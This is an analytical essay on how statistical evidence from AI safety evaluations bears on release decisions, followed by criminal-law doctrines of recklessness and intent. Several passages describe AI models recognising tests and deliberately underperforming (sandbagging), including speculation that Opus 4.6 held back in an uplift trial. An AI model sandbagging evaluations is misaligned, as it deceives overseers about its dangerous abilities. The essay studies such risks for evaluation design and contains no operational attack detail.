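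After 60 failures in 60 trials, the success rate could still be 5 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of failures, with no successes, needed to conclude that the rate is below a given level. It takes 29 for 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. The trials have to be independent, so 60 rewordings of one question count as far fewer than 60 trials. They also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.

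A reported score of 0 per cent therefore means little unless the developer also gives the number of trials. Even then, companies count in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results from several companies. OpenAI ran one task repeatedly, while Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if its Gemini model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the difficulty.

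Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a developer's mind. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a model responds harmfully to 1 per cent of prompts or to 0.5 per cent. If 520 prompts produce no harmful response, the odds of the higher rate fall about 14-fold. If the choice is between 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the same result lowers the odds by only about a quarter. A test set of this size therefore provides good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about the rare ones that matter most for catastrophes.

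Having a team attack the model is an alternative to running more prompts. In another of Kaur's examples, the team succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If unsafe models fail on 0.1 per cent of ordinary test prompts and safe models on 0.05 per cent, one failed attempt by that team is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts. But if the team can also break 90 per cent of safe models, its failure is no evidence of safety. Companies often report how frequently attacks succeed against a model, but that number alone doesn't show whether their attackers succeed less often against safe models than unsafe ones.

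Long tasks raise another difficulty, because testers often break them into steps and start the model at the beginning of each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four steps and a model that has failed ten times at each. They ask how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the answer is 169 attempts at individual steps. If the attacker keeps the progress already made, it is only 10. Criminals who have broken into a network can often keep their foothold and try again, so the smaller number may be the relevant one. Both numbers rest on the assumption that the model will do no better in an attacker's hands than it did from the testers' starting points.

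### Abilities that tests miss

Running more trials doesn't help if the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a test of finding and exploiting a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5 per cent of the time. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and it succeeded 71 per cent of the time on its first attempt and every time when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more.

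Weak elicitation lowers the share of dangerous models that a test catches. In the worked example that share was 90 per cent. If it were 50 per cent, a model that passed would have a 3.2 per cent chance of being dangerous and a 0.32 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is over the limit. The share would have to be at least 69 per cent for a pass to justify release. The natural standard for misuse elicitation is that testers have to do better than the likely attackers. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safeguards, but they lose most of that lead if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

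Some models can also recognise a test and perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The trials are then no longer independent, because a model that recognises a test of hacking skills can fail 60 tasks for a single reason. Kaur points out that extra questions then add little, since every answer depends on the same strategy. Further training can sometimes force a model to show an ability, but only if the trainers have examples of the skill, and they would have none for a kind of attack that no human had discovered.

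A saturated test has the opposite fault, since nearly every model reaches the score that was meant to signal danger. Anthropic had this problem with a set of virology questions on which human experts had averaged 22.1 per cent. The system card it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 treats the test as saturated because an earlier, weaker model had already beaten the experts. If a test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of safe ones, a positive result doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous, even if the score looks alarming.

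Developers can set the trigger below the level they fear, leaving a safety buffer for abilities the test missed and for progress between tests. Suppose danger begins at a score of 60, better elicitation could add 7 points, and a model could gain 8 points before the next test. A trigger at 45 would cover both. The buffer must be larger if the developer tests less often or if attackers have longer to experiment.

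Some buffers rely on warning signs instead of points on one scale. A developer might test for the ability to fix mistakes in harmless laboratory procedures because it expects this to appear before the ability to coach someone through making a pathogen. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this plan can fail. The gap between the warning sign and the danger may be so short that a model crosses it between tests. Both abilities may also appear together because they depend on the same underlying improvement, in which case testing more often does not help.

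### Danger shown and danger not ruled out

When test results are uncertain, a developer can act only after it has shown that a model is dangerous, or it can act unless it has shown that the model is safe. These two policies often lead to different decisions, even with the same test and the same tolerated risk.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of 10 runs. The exact 95 per cent interval for its success rate is about 3 to 56 per cent. Suppose a developer tolerates a success rate of up to 5 per cent. If the developer acts only when danger is shown, it carries on, because the true rate could be 3 per cent. If it acts unless danger is ruled out, it adds safeguards, because the rate could be far above 5 per cent. The second rule would also require safeguards for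 Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten runs, because ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of about 26 per cent.

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on this test that fires when the lower end of the interval is above zero. One success in any number of runs lifts the exact lower end above zero, so a single lucky run can still decide the matter, which they wanted to prevent. Their better argument for the rule is that no model had completed the attack before 2026, so even one success marks a real change in ability. They also insist on fixing the amount of computation the model may use in each run, because a model that fails with less computation may succeed with more.

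In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner gave the main argument for letting the standard of evidence vary. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, he pointed out, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that a runaway reaction would not occur, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

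In the worked example, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a delay $2 billion, so the developer needs to be 98 per cent sure that a model is safe before releasing it. If the catastrophe cost only $10 billion and the evidence about the model stayed the same, the break-even chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent. Even a model known to be dangerous would then be worth releasing, because its chance of causing the catastrophe is 10 per cent.

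Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do. Testers could likewise report a 19 per cent chance of danger and leave the decision to the company's management or a regulator. That would be better than a bare "pass" or "fail", because it separates the evidence from the judgement about how serious a mistake would be. But Rudner had already pointed out that anyone who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence supports it. In AI testing, someone has to decide when elicitation has gone far enough and whether a nearly complete procedure counts as a success, and those decisions affect the figure before management sees it.

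The burden of proof also affects the incentive to test well. If developers only have to act on proof of danger, the developer with the weakest tests faces the fewest restrictions. If they have to rule danger out, weak tests lead to more safeguards, and developers can avoid unnecessary safeguards by testing better. This is a strong reason to put the burden on the developer, at least for harms on the scale of a pandemic.

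Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, take this approach furthest. They want regulators to require developers to list the assumptions behind a reassuring result. These include the assumptions that the testers considered every important route to harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Development would stop if a test showed unacceptable danger or the developer could not justify the assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so their rule would come close to a general halt on development.

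A milder version of the policy also has drawbacks. Safeguards that block questions about pathogens get in the way of doctors and biologists. And as models approach the maximum score on existing tests, developers will be unable to rule out danger for almost any new model, so the trigger will fire for nearly all of them and no longer help to tell them apart. A developer could write harder tests, or make the safeguards standard and focus its testing on the next level of danger.

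Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 uses two cut-offs on some tests. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50 per cent counted towards ruling out the company's third safety level, and one above 80 per cent counted towards showing that the model had reached it. Scores in between, where the two policies disagree, called for more evaluation and left room for judgement. With several attempts at each task, Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 per cent, both between the cut-offs, and Anthropic judged from its other results that the model was below the level of concern.

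Companies say they look at all the evidence together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends this because one test will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Several tests can provide much stronger evidence than one if their errors are unrelated. In the worked example, passing two such tests would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 0.08 per cent. But if both tests miss the same dangerous models, perhaps because those models recognise when they are being tested, the chance stays at 0.65 per cent, the same as after passing the first test alone.

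### The Opus 4 uplift trial

For the same model, Anthropic ran a trial to see how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. A control group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

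Anthropic decided in advance that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The control group scored 25 per cent on average (±13 points), compared with 42 per cent (±11) for people with Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent (±13) for people with Opus 4. The uplift was therefore 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

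The result for Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the lower cut-off of 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the third safety level. That caution is reasonable because the groups were small. The card doesn't define the ± or give an interval for the uplift, but a rough 95 per cent interval includes the cut-off on either of two readings. On the favourable reading, in which ±13 is the spread of scores within a group of nine, the interval runs from about 1.75 to 3.6 times. If ±13 is already a 95 per cent margin for the average, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4 times.

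No model could have reached the upper cut-off, an uplift of 5 times. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even a perfect score by everyone using Claude would have been an uplift of only 4 times. The card also gives an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. A developer that sets a trigger as a multiple has to consider what the control group is likely to score, or it may set one that no model can reach.

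It also has to decide what the control group may use. Anthropic compared models with the tools available in 2023, and OpenAI's framework uses those available in 2021. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, a fixed year prevents each new model from looking harmless merely because the previous one was nearly as capable. But as the baseline ages, it becomes less like the tools a real attacker can choose from.

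Planning on paper is also easier than working in a laboratory, where people need practical skill, materials and persistence. Anthropic acknowledged this but said it kept the cut-offs at a similar level to be conservative. It was not sure how uplift in a test translated into uplift in the real world.

Later trials have put models close to other cut-offs without settling the question. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with experts measured uplifts of 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, against a cut-off of 2. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The groups were small and no confidence intervals were published, so both the rise towards 2 and the later drop could be due to chance. The drop could also have occurred because Opus 4.6 recognised the trial and held back.

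### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

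The participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that laboratories use as a harmless tool. Together these tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. Hong and colleagues correctly called the difference non-significant, but that does not show that AI made no difference.

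Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At 21 of 22 points in the procedures, a larger share of people with AI than without got at least that far. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which Hong and colleagues added after seeing the data, AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

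Whether an uplift in this range is acceptable depends on the developer's limit on added risk. In the earlier example with ten groups of would-be attackers a year, a model reached that limit if it doubled each group's chance of success. An uplift of 1.42 would be acceptable there and one of 2.62 would not, so the developer can't tell from the trial whether the models exceeded the limit.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose that a model is dangerous if it doubles those odds, that 5 per cent of models do so, and that the trial wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. A non-significant result then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 5 to 3.4 per cent.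 At the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe used above, the remaining risk is 0.34 per cent, which still exceeds the 0.2 per cent limit. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from such a low baseline.

The trial may also have understated what AI could do for a determined attacker. Forty per cent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to the model, and the four hours of training in using AI came before the laboratory work began. On the other hand, the organisers provided the laboratory and its supplies, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial used models from mid-2025, which had been overtaken by the time the results appeared in February 2026, and today's models are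 far more capable.

### Models that turn scores into probabilities

In the worked example, the 10 per cent chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe was an assumption. Researchers have begun to estimate such figures with quantitative risk models, which divide an attack into parts and estimate each one. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the parts are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying them gives the expected yearly loss. Murray and colleagues built nine such models, for attacks ranging from ransomware to the disruption of infrastructure.

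To connect the models to test scores, researchers told experts the hardest task that an AI could complete on a set of hacking problems and asked how that ability would change each part of an attack. Nine experts did this for one ransomware scenario. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and combined them. This produced a spread of possible losses for each level of ability, which a developer could use to find the score at which losses would exceed its limit.

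The work is slow because each expert has to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, so Murray and colleagues also had an AI model play the part of five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times the model's estimate. A developer that used an AI panel to set a trigger could therefore end up with one that is too lenient. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) investigates such panels further and treats their reliability as an open question.

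Murray and colleagues modeled nine scenarios and estimated that AI available in 2025 already raised the expected loss in seven of them. They advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They built the models to let experts see which estimate they disagreed about.

Anterola and colleagues use a similar calculation to estimate how effective safeguards would need to be. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime damage, not counting the help AI gives defenders. To keep the increase below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would allow. Many of the inputs are the researchers' own placeholders, so the percentage is only illustrative, but an auditor could check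 whether a developer had met such a target.

Any such target also depends on how safeguards combine. If each of two safeguards fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. *R-BED* warns against assuming independence without evidence. If the same trick defeats both, both still fail one time in 100.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues concluded that nobody can set a comparable trigger yet. Researchers can estimate the parts of a cyberattack from records of past crimes, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that experts have to imagine them. Existing tests also concentrate on ideas and planning, where AI already helps a great deal. That help may barely change the overall danger while the later steps remain hard. If a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through the later steps, even a perfect plan can't raise its overall chance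 of success above 1 in 1,000. Anterola and colleagues would like a trigger based on acquiring materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it. Those steps stop most groups, but there are hardly any tests for them. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) tries to fill part of the gap by estimating the chance that each step in a model's written instructions would work. It then adjusts for how often people might try, using American data on mass murder, which may be a poor guide to bioterrorism.

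*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) has gone furthest in linking a trial result to the probability of a disaster. Righetti, of the non-profit GovAI and later a senior author of the novice trial, modelled attacks by individuals or very small groups that cause an epidemic. The model starts with the number of people with a given level of education, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would avoid being stopped, how many would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic.

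Righetti's trigger has two parts. A randomised trial would have to show that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts would have to find AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Righetti estimated that, without further safeguards, a model that met both conditions would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent for the higher figure. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their middle estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Both central estimates of the increase exceed 0.2 percentage points, so a developer that tolerated only that much added risk a year would need to act whichever was closer to the truth.

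Hong and colleagues' trial looks more reassuring against this trigger than against a doubling. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 10 percentage points fewer successes with AI to 7 points more, which excludes a rise of 10 points for those people, tasks and models. Righetti estimated that only about 1 per cent of science and engineering graduates could make such a virus without AI, so an extra 10 points would multiply that share by eleven, far more than a doubling.

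## Knowledge, recklessness and negligence

How much blame a person deserves for going ahead with something dangerous depends on more than the chance of disaster, even when that chance is well estimated. Criminal courts ask what the person was aware of at the time and, in some countries, what attitude the person took to the possible harm. Whether a death is murder, a lesser killing or no crime at all can depend on the answers.

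### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. The code has no legal force of its own, but many legislatures have adopted all or part of it, according to Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer*. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the code has influenced American criminal law most through its definitions of culpability.

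Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, reproduced by the UMKC School of Law, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose a contractor blows up an old warehouse and kills a night watchman inside. The contractor acted purposely if the aim was to kill the watchman, and knowingly if the contractor was aware that the death was practically certain. The contractor was reckless if he consciously disregarded "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", for example by setting off the charges after seeing a light in a window, and negligent if he never thought about watchmen but should have.

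Recklessness and negligence both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The difference is that a reckless contractor noticed the risk and a negligent one did not.

Knowledge of a result requires a much higher probability than recklessness does. The code also makes taking a risk reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. The drafters' commentary gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient, reasonably believing that the patient has no safer chance. The definition of knowledge makes no exception for good reasons, so someone who knowingly causes a death needs a separate defence, such as having chosen the lesser evil.

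The standard of knowledge is lower for facts that already exist. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. If the contractor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that someone is in the warehouse, a court can find that they knew it was occupied. If they are sure it is occupied but think the blast has a 90 per cent chance of killing the occupant, they are probably only reckless about the death, because 90 per cent is less than practical certainty.

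Under the Model Penal Code, a knowing killing is murder. A reckless killing is manslaughter, or murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life, and a negligent killing is a lesser offence. Jurors may find these distinctions hard to apply. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues found that ordinary people had great difficulty telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct but distinguished the other mental states fairly well.

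### Risks that a person never noticed

English law once counted some people as reckless even though they had not noticed the risk. The E-Law Resources case note *R v G & R* describes two boys, aged 11 and 12, who lit newspapers outside a shop while camping overnight. They threw the papers under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and caused over £1 million of damage. A jury convicted them under the rule from an earlier case, *Caldwell*, that a person was reckless if they gave no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to an ordinary adult.

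In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the convictions and overruled *Caldwell*. A person is now reckless about a result only if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and, in the circumstances known to them, it is unreasonable to take that risk. Lord Bingham reasoned that people who genuinely fail to see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that.

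The philosopher Antony Duff had argued that some failures to notice are worse than stupidity. A bridegroom who misses his wedding because he forgot it shows how little he cares about it, and someone who never wonders whether their conduct will hurt other people may show the same indifference towards them. The argument is persuasive for callous adults but not for the two boys, and the *Caldwell* rule did not distinguish between them.

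As the Victorian Law Reform Commission explains in *Recklessness*, English courts ask whether it was reasonable to take the risk in the circumstances, and do not require the risk to be "substantial". Australian states differ on how likely the accused must have thought the harm was. For recklessly causing serious injury, Victoria has required that the accused foresaw injury as probable, while New South Wales has required only that they foresaw it as possible.

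### Wilful blindness

If awareness makes a person culpable, people have a reason not to find things out. A courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs may deliberately avoid opening it. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat such a person as if they knew.

The leading American statement of the doctrine comes from a civil dispute over deep fryers. The French company SEB had an American patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent marking, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents that its product might infringe, but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer found none, and Pentalpha supplied its copies to American sellers.

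In 2011 the US Supreme Court, in *Global-Tech Appliances*, set two conditions for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, a defendant in the case, met both conditions. The traditional justification for the doctrine is that wilfully blind defendants are as culpable as those who actually know. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy.

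The Court set its standard above recklessness, so deliberate indifference to a known risk was not enough. The standard is also stricter than the Model Penal Code's rule, which requires awareness of a high probability but not deliberate avoidance. Requiring deliberate steps can favour people who do nothing. If the warehouse contractor cancels an inspection for fear of what it might find, a prosecutor can cite the cancellation as a deliberate step. A contractor who was just as suspicious but never arranged an inspection may have taken no such step.

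### Accepting a possible harm

Germany, Italy and many other civil-law countries have no separate category of recklessness. If a person foresaw that their actions might kill someone and carried on, the law treats a resulting death as either an intentional or a negligent killing. It is intentional if they accepted the death (dolus eventualis) and negligent if they trusted that it would not happen (conscious negligence). In Germany, the maximum sentence for negligent killing is five years, while murder carries life imprisonment.

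Germany's Federal Court of Justice restated its test for intentional killing in BGH (2020). A person kills intentionally if they recognise death as a possible and not entirely remote result and approve of it, or at least resign themselves to it for the sake of a goal. This applies even if they are indifferent to the death or want to avoid it. A killing counts as conscious negligence only if the person trusts seriously, and not just vaguely, that nobody will die.

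Scholars disagree about whether acceptance adds anything to foresight. Some theories hold that a person who acts with an unresolved doubt has accepted the risk by acting. A knife-thrower who is confident of missing their partner has resolved the doubt, so a fatal throw would be negligent. The German scholar Ingeborg Puppe looks instead at the size of the danger. In her view, a person acts intentionally if the danger is so great that a sensible person would act only if willing to accept the harm. An advantage of this approach is that groundless optimism is no defence to a charge of intentional killing.

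The objection to relying on foresight alone is that it covers too much. Many people who speed through a busy street know that they might kill someone, but few would call every resulting death an intentional killing. Other theories therefore require an act of will, meaning that the person weighed the harm against a goal and accepted it for the sake of that goal. A test that goes back to the German jurist Reinhard Frank asks whether the person would still have acted if they had been certain of the harm. This test is weak because the court has to judge what the person would have done in a situation that never arose, and may end up judging their character.

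Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, reviewed these theories in *Cassazione Penale, Sezioni Unite, 18 settembre 2014 n. 38343* (2014), along with earlier cases that show how much a person's goal can matter. In one, a man escaping the police drove a stolen two-tonne van through several red lights at about 100 kilometres an hour and killed someone at a junction. The courts eventually treated this as dolus eventualis because he had put his escape ahead of other people's lives. In another, a driver upset after a quarrel sped through a red light and killed a couple on a motorcycle. He panicked and cried out that he had killed them. The court considered his shock hard to reconcile with having accepted their deaths, and treated his crime as negligent homicide.

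A person's past experience can matter as much. In one of the cases, a man with HIV had unprotected sex with his wife without telling her, and she died. He had little education and had seen no decline in his own health, and the courts found he had convinced himself that she would not be harmed. In another, a woman infected her partner over several years. Her husband had died of AIDS, so she fully understood the danger, and the courts found she had acted intentionally.

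### The Berlin street race

Shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016, two men raced their cars along the Kurfürstendamm, one of Berlin's main shopping streets. One of them, called H. in the judgments, drove through a red light at 160 to 170 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 50, and hit a car crossing on green, killing its driver. In 2017 a Berlin court convicted both racers of murder and sentenced them to life imprisonment. *Developments in German Criminal Law* describes this as a first in Germany for a killing of this kind.

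The BGH (2018) quashed the convictions, partly because of timing. The trial court had found that the men accepted a possible death "at the latest" as they entered the junction. By then neither could have avoided the crash, and a person must have the intent while their acts or omissions can still cause the death. The trial court had also dismissed the danger to the racers themselves because, it said, drivers of such cars feel as safe as in a tank or a castle. The BGH found no basis for this generalisation. A driver who knows that a crash could kill them too may well trust that there will be none.

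A second trial ended in the same verdicts, with more detailed findings. H. had seen the red light from about 250 metres away, when he could still brake, and had accelerated to win. He knew there was still traffic, that he could not see into the side street and that he would be unable to react if a car came out. He had told a psychologist that he avoided this risk by day but took it at night. He expected the front of his car to hit the side of any crossing car, and thought he would escape with minor injuries.

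In 2020 the BGH upheld H.'s murder conviction. H. greatly overestimated his driving ability, but he knew that no manoeuvre could prevent a collision once a car appeared, so he had no basis for trusting that things would go well. Although a crash would have lost him the race, the court accepted the finding that he wanted to win so badly that he was ultimately indifferent to the other possible consequences.

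Even so, the BGH rejected a finding that H. had knowingly endangered a wider group of people, because the trial court had not shown that he foresaw and accepted a chain of further collisions. It also quashed the conviction of the other driver, N., because agreeing to race does not mean agreeing to kill. In 2021, after a third trial, a court convicted N. of attempted murder and sentenced him to 13 years in prison, which the BGH later upheld. Germany had meanwhile made illegal racing a separate crime, with up to ten years in prison if someone dies, so a court can now impose a severe sentence without finding that a racer accepted a death.

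### The ThyssenKrupp fire

The ThyssenKrupp case raised the same question about company managers. On the night of 5 December 2007, a steel strip at the company's Turin plant rubbed against the machinery and set fire to oil and oily paper on the floor. The flames burst a hose of high-pressure hydraulic oil. A cloud of burning oil spread 12 metres and engulfed workers who had come to fight the fire with short-range extinguishers, killing seven of them.

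The company had decided to close the plant and move its equipment elsewhere. After a fire destroyed another of its plants in 2006, the group had made fire prevention a priority and set aside several million euros for its Italian subsidiary. An insurer's consultants recommended automatic fire detection and extinguishing for the Turin line. The subsidiary's chief executive, Espenhahn, postponed the spending until after the line had moved. Inspectors who visited after the Turin fire found 116 irregularities.

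Aimi (2017), in *Si conclude definitivamente il processo ThyssenKrupp*, follows the case through the courts. In 2011 the trial court convicted Espenhahn of intentional homicide based on dolus eventualis and sentenced him to 16 years and six months. It convicted five other managers of negligent homicide with foresight of the harm. In 2013 the appeal court reduced Espenhahn's conviction to that lesser offence and his sentence to ten years. The Corte di Cassazione agreed in 2014 that the killings were negligent, but ordered new sentences, partly because an automatic system could not have been ready before mid-2009 even if the company had acted quickly. The six final sentences ranged from six years and eight months to nine years and eight months.

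The trial judges had distinguished Espenhahn, the chief executive, from the other managers, who could hope that he would use his greater powers to prevent a disaster. Espenhahn, they reasoned, had nobody above him to rely on. The appeal court found neither point convincing. It thought Espenhahn had hoped that the workers would stay lucky, and it asked whether he would have made the same decision if he had been certain that the deaths would follow.

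The prosecutor objected that Espenhahn had no rational basis for hope. The most skilled workers had left, the firefighting equipment had run down, and the emergency plan sent workers towards a fire. The prosecutor also argued that the appeal court's test would make dolus eventualis almost impossible to prove in workplace safety cases. Lives are worth so much more than the money a manager saves that hardly any manager would go ahead if certain that someone would die.

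The Corte di Cassazione replied that handling a known risk badly is typical of negligence. If accepting a risk were enough for intent, a crime defined by a death would become a crime of creating danger. The prosecution has to show that the person clearly pictured the specific harm, weighed it against their goal and chose to act even if it meant causing that harm. Hoping the harm won't happen is no excuse in itself, but a court may look at the reasons for that hope. According to lecture slides from the University of Ferrara, Frank's test became only one of several criteria. Others include how far the conduct departed from the lawful standard, how long it lasted and how badly the harm would affect the person who risked it.

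Asking whether a manager accepted the harm lets courts distinguish negligence from murder, but it favours managers who avoid learning the details of a danger. A chief executive who studies how a fire could kill people and then postpones installing sprinklers gives the prosecution better evidence of intent than one who refuses to think about it. The difference would matter less under the Model Penal Code, where awareness of the risk can be enough for recklessness even if the person never accepted the harm.

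### How large is a substantial risk?

In 1997 Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, skied fast down a slope at Vail in Colorado, lost control and killed another skier. Two lower courts dismissed a charge of reckless manslaughter because they thought the chance of a death had not been above 50%. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court disagreed and sent Hall to trial, noting that firing a revolver at someone's head is a substantial risk even if only one of its six chambers is loaded. The jury convicted Hall of the lesser offence of criminally negligent homicide.

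No American court has turned "substantial" into a fixed percentage, and a fixed percentage would make little sense, because a 1 per cent chance of killing a neighbour is far more serious than a 1 per cent chance of scratching the neighbour's car. In a 1947 civil case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is the same comparison as in the break-even calculation. If the cost of the precaution stays the same but the possible harm is larger, a smaller chance of that harm is enough to make omitting the precaution negligent.

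Recklessness requires a gross deviation from acceptable behaviour, not just a risk on the wrong side of the break-even point. Jurors judge this without a formula. They also consider why the person took the risk, so they may judge racing to a hospital differently from racing for fun at the same speed.

Some theorists would drop the requirement of a substantial risk. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that culpability depends on whether the person's reasons justified the risk as they saw it. Imposing even a tiny risk for a bad enough reason would then be culpable. This approach works well for small chances of enormous harm, which a fixed minimum might exclude. However, it could criminalize driving across town on a whim, since every car journey carries some chance of killing a pedestrian. A minimum level of risk spares people from having to justify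 to a court every small danger they create.

As the possible harm grows, a smaller probability is enough to make the risk unjustifiable, and so potentially reckless. But greater possible harm can also make dolus eventualis harder to establish, because it is harder to believe that the person accepted that harm, especially if they would be among the victims. Someone who takes a small chance of destroying their own city may be plainly reckless under American law, while a German or Italian court could find that they trusted it would not happen.

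### The aggregation puzzle

A person who takes a 1 per cent risk of killing someone does not know that anyone will die. If they take it 100 times, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent. After 459 times, it is just over 99 per cent, which many people would call practically certain. Yet the person may have been no more certain of killing someone the last time than the first.

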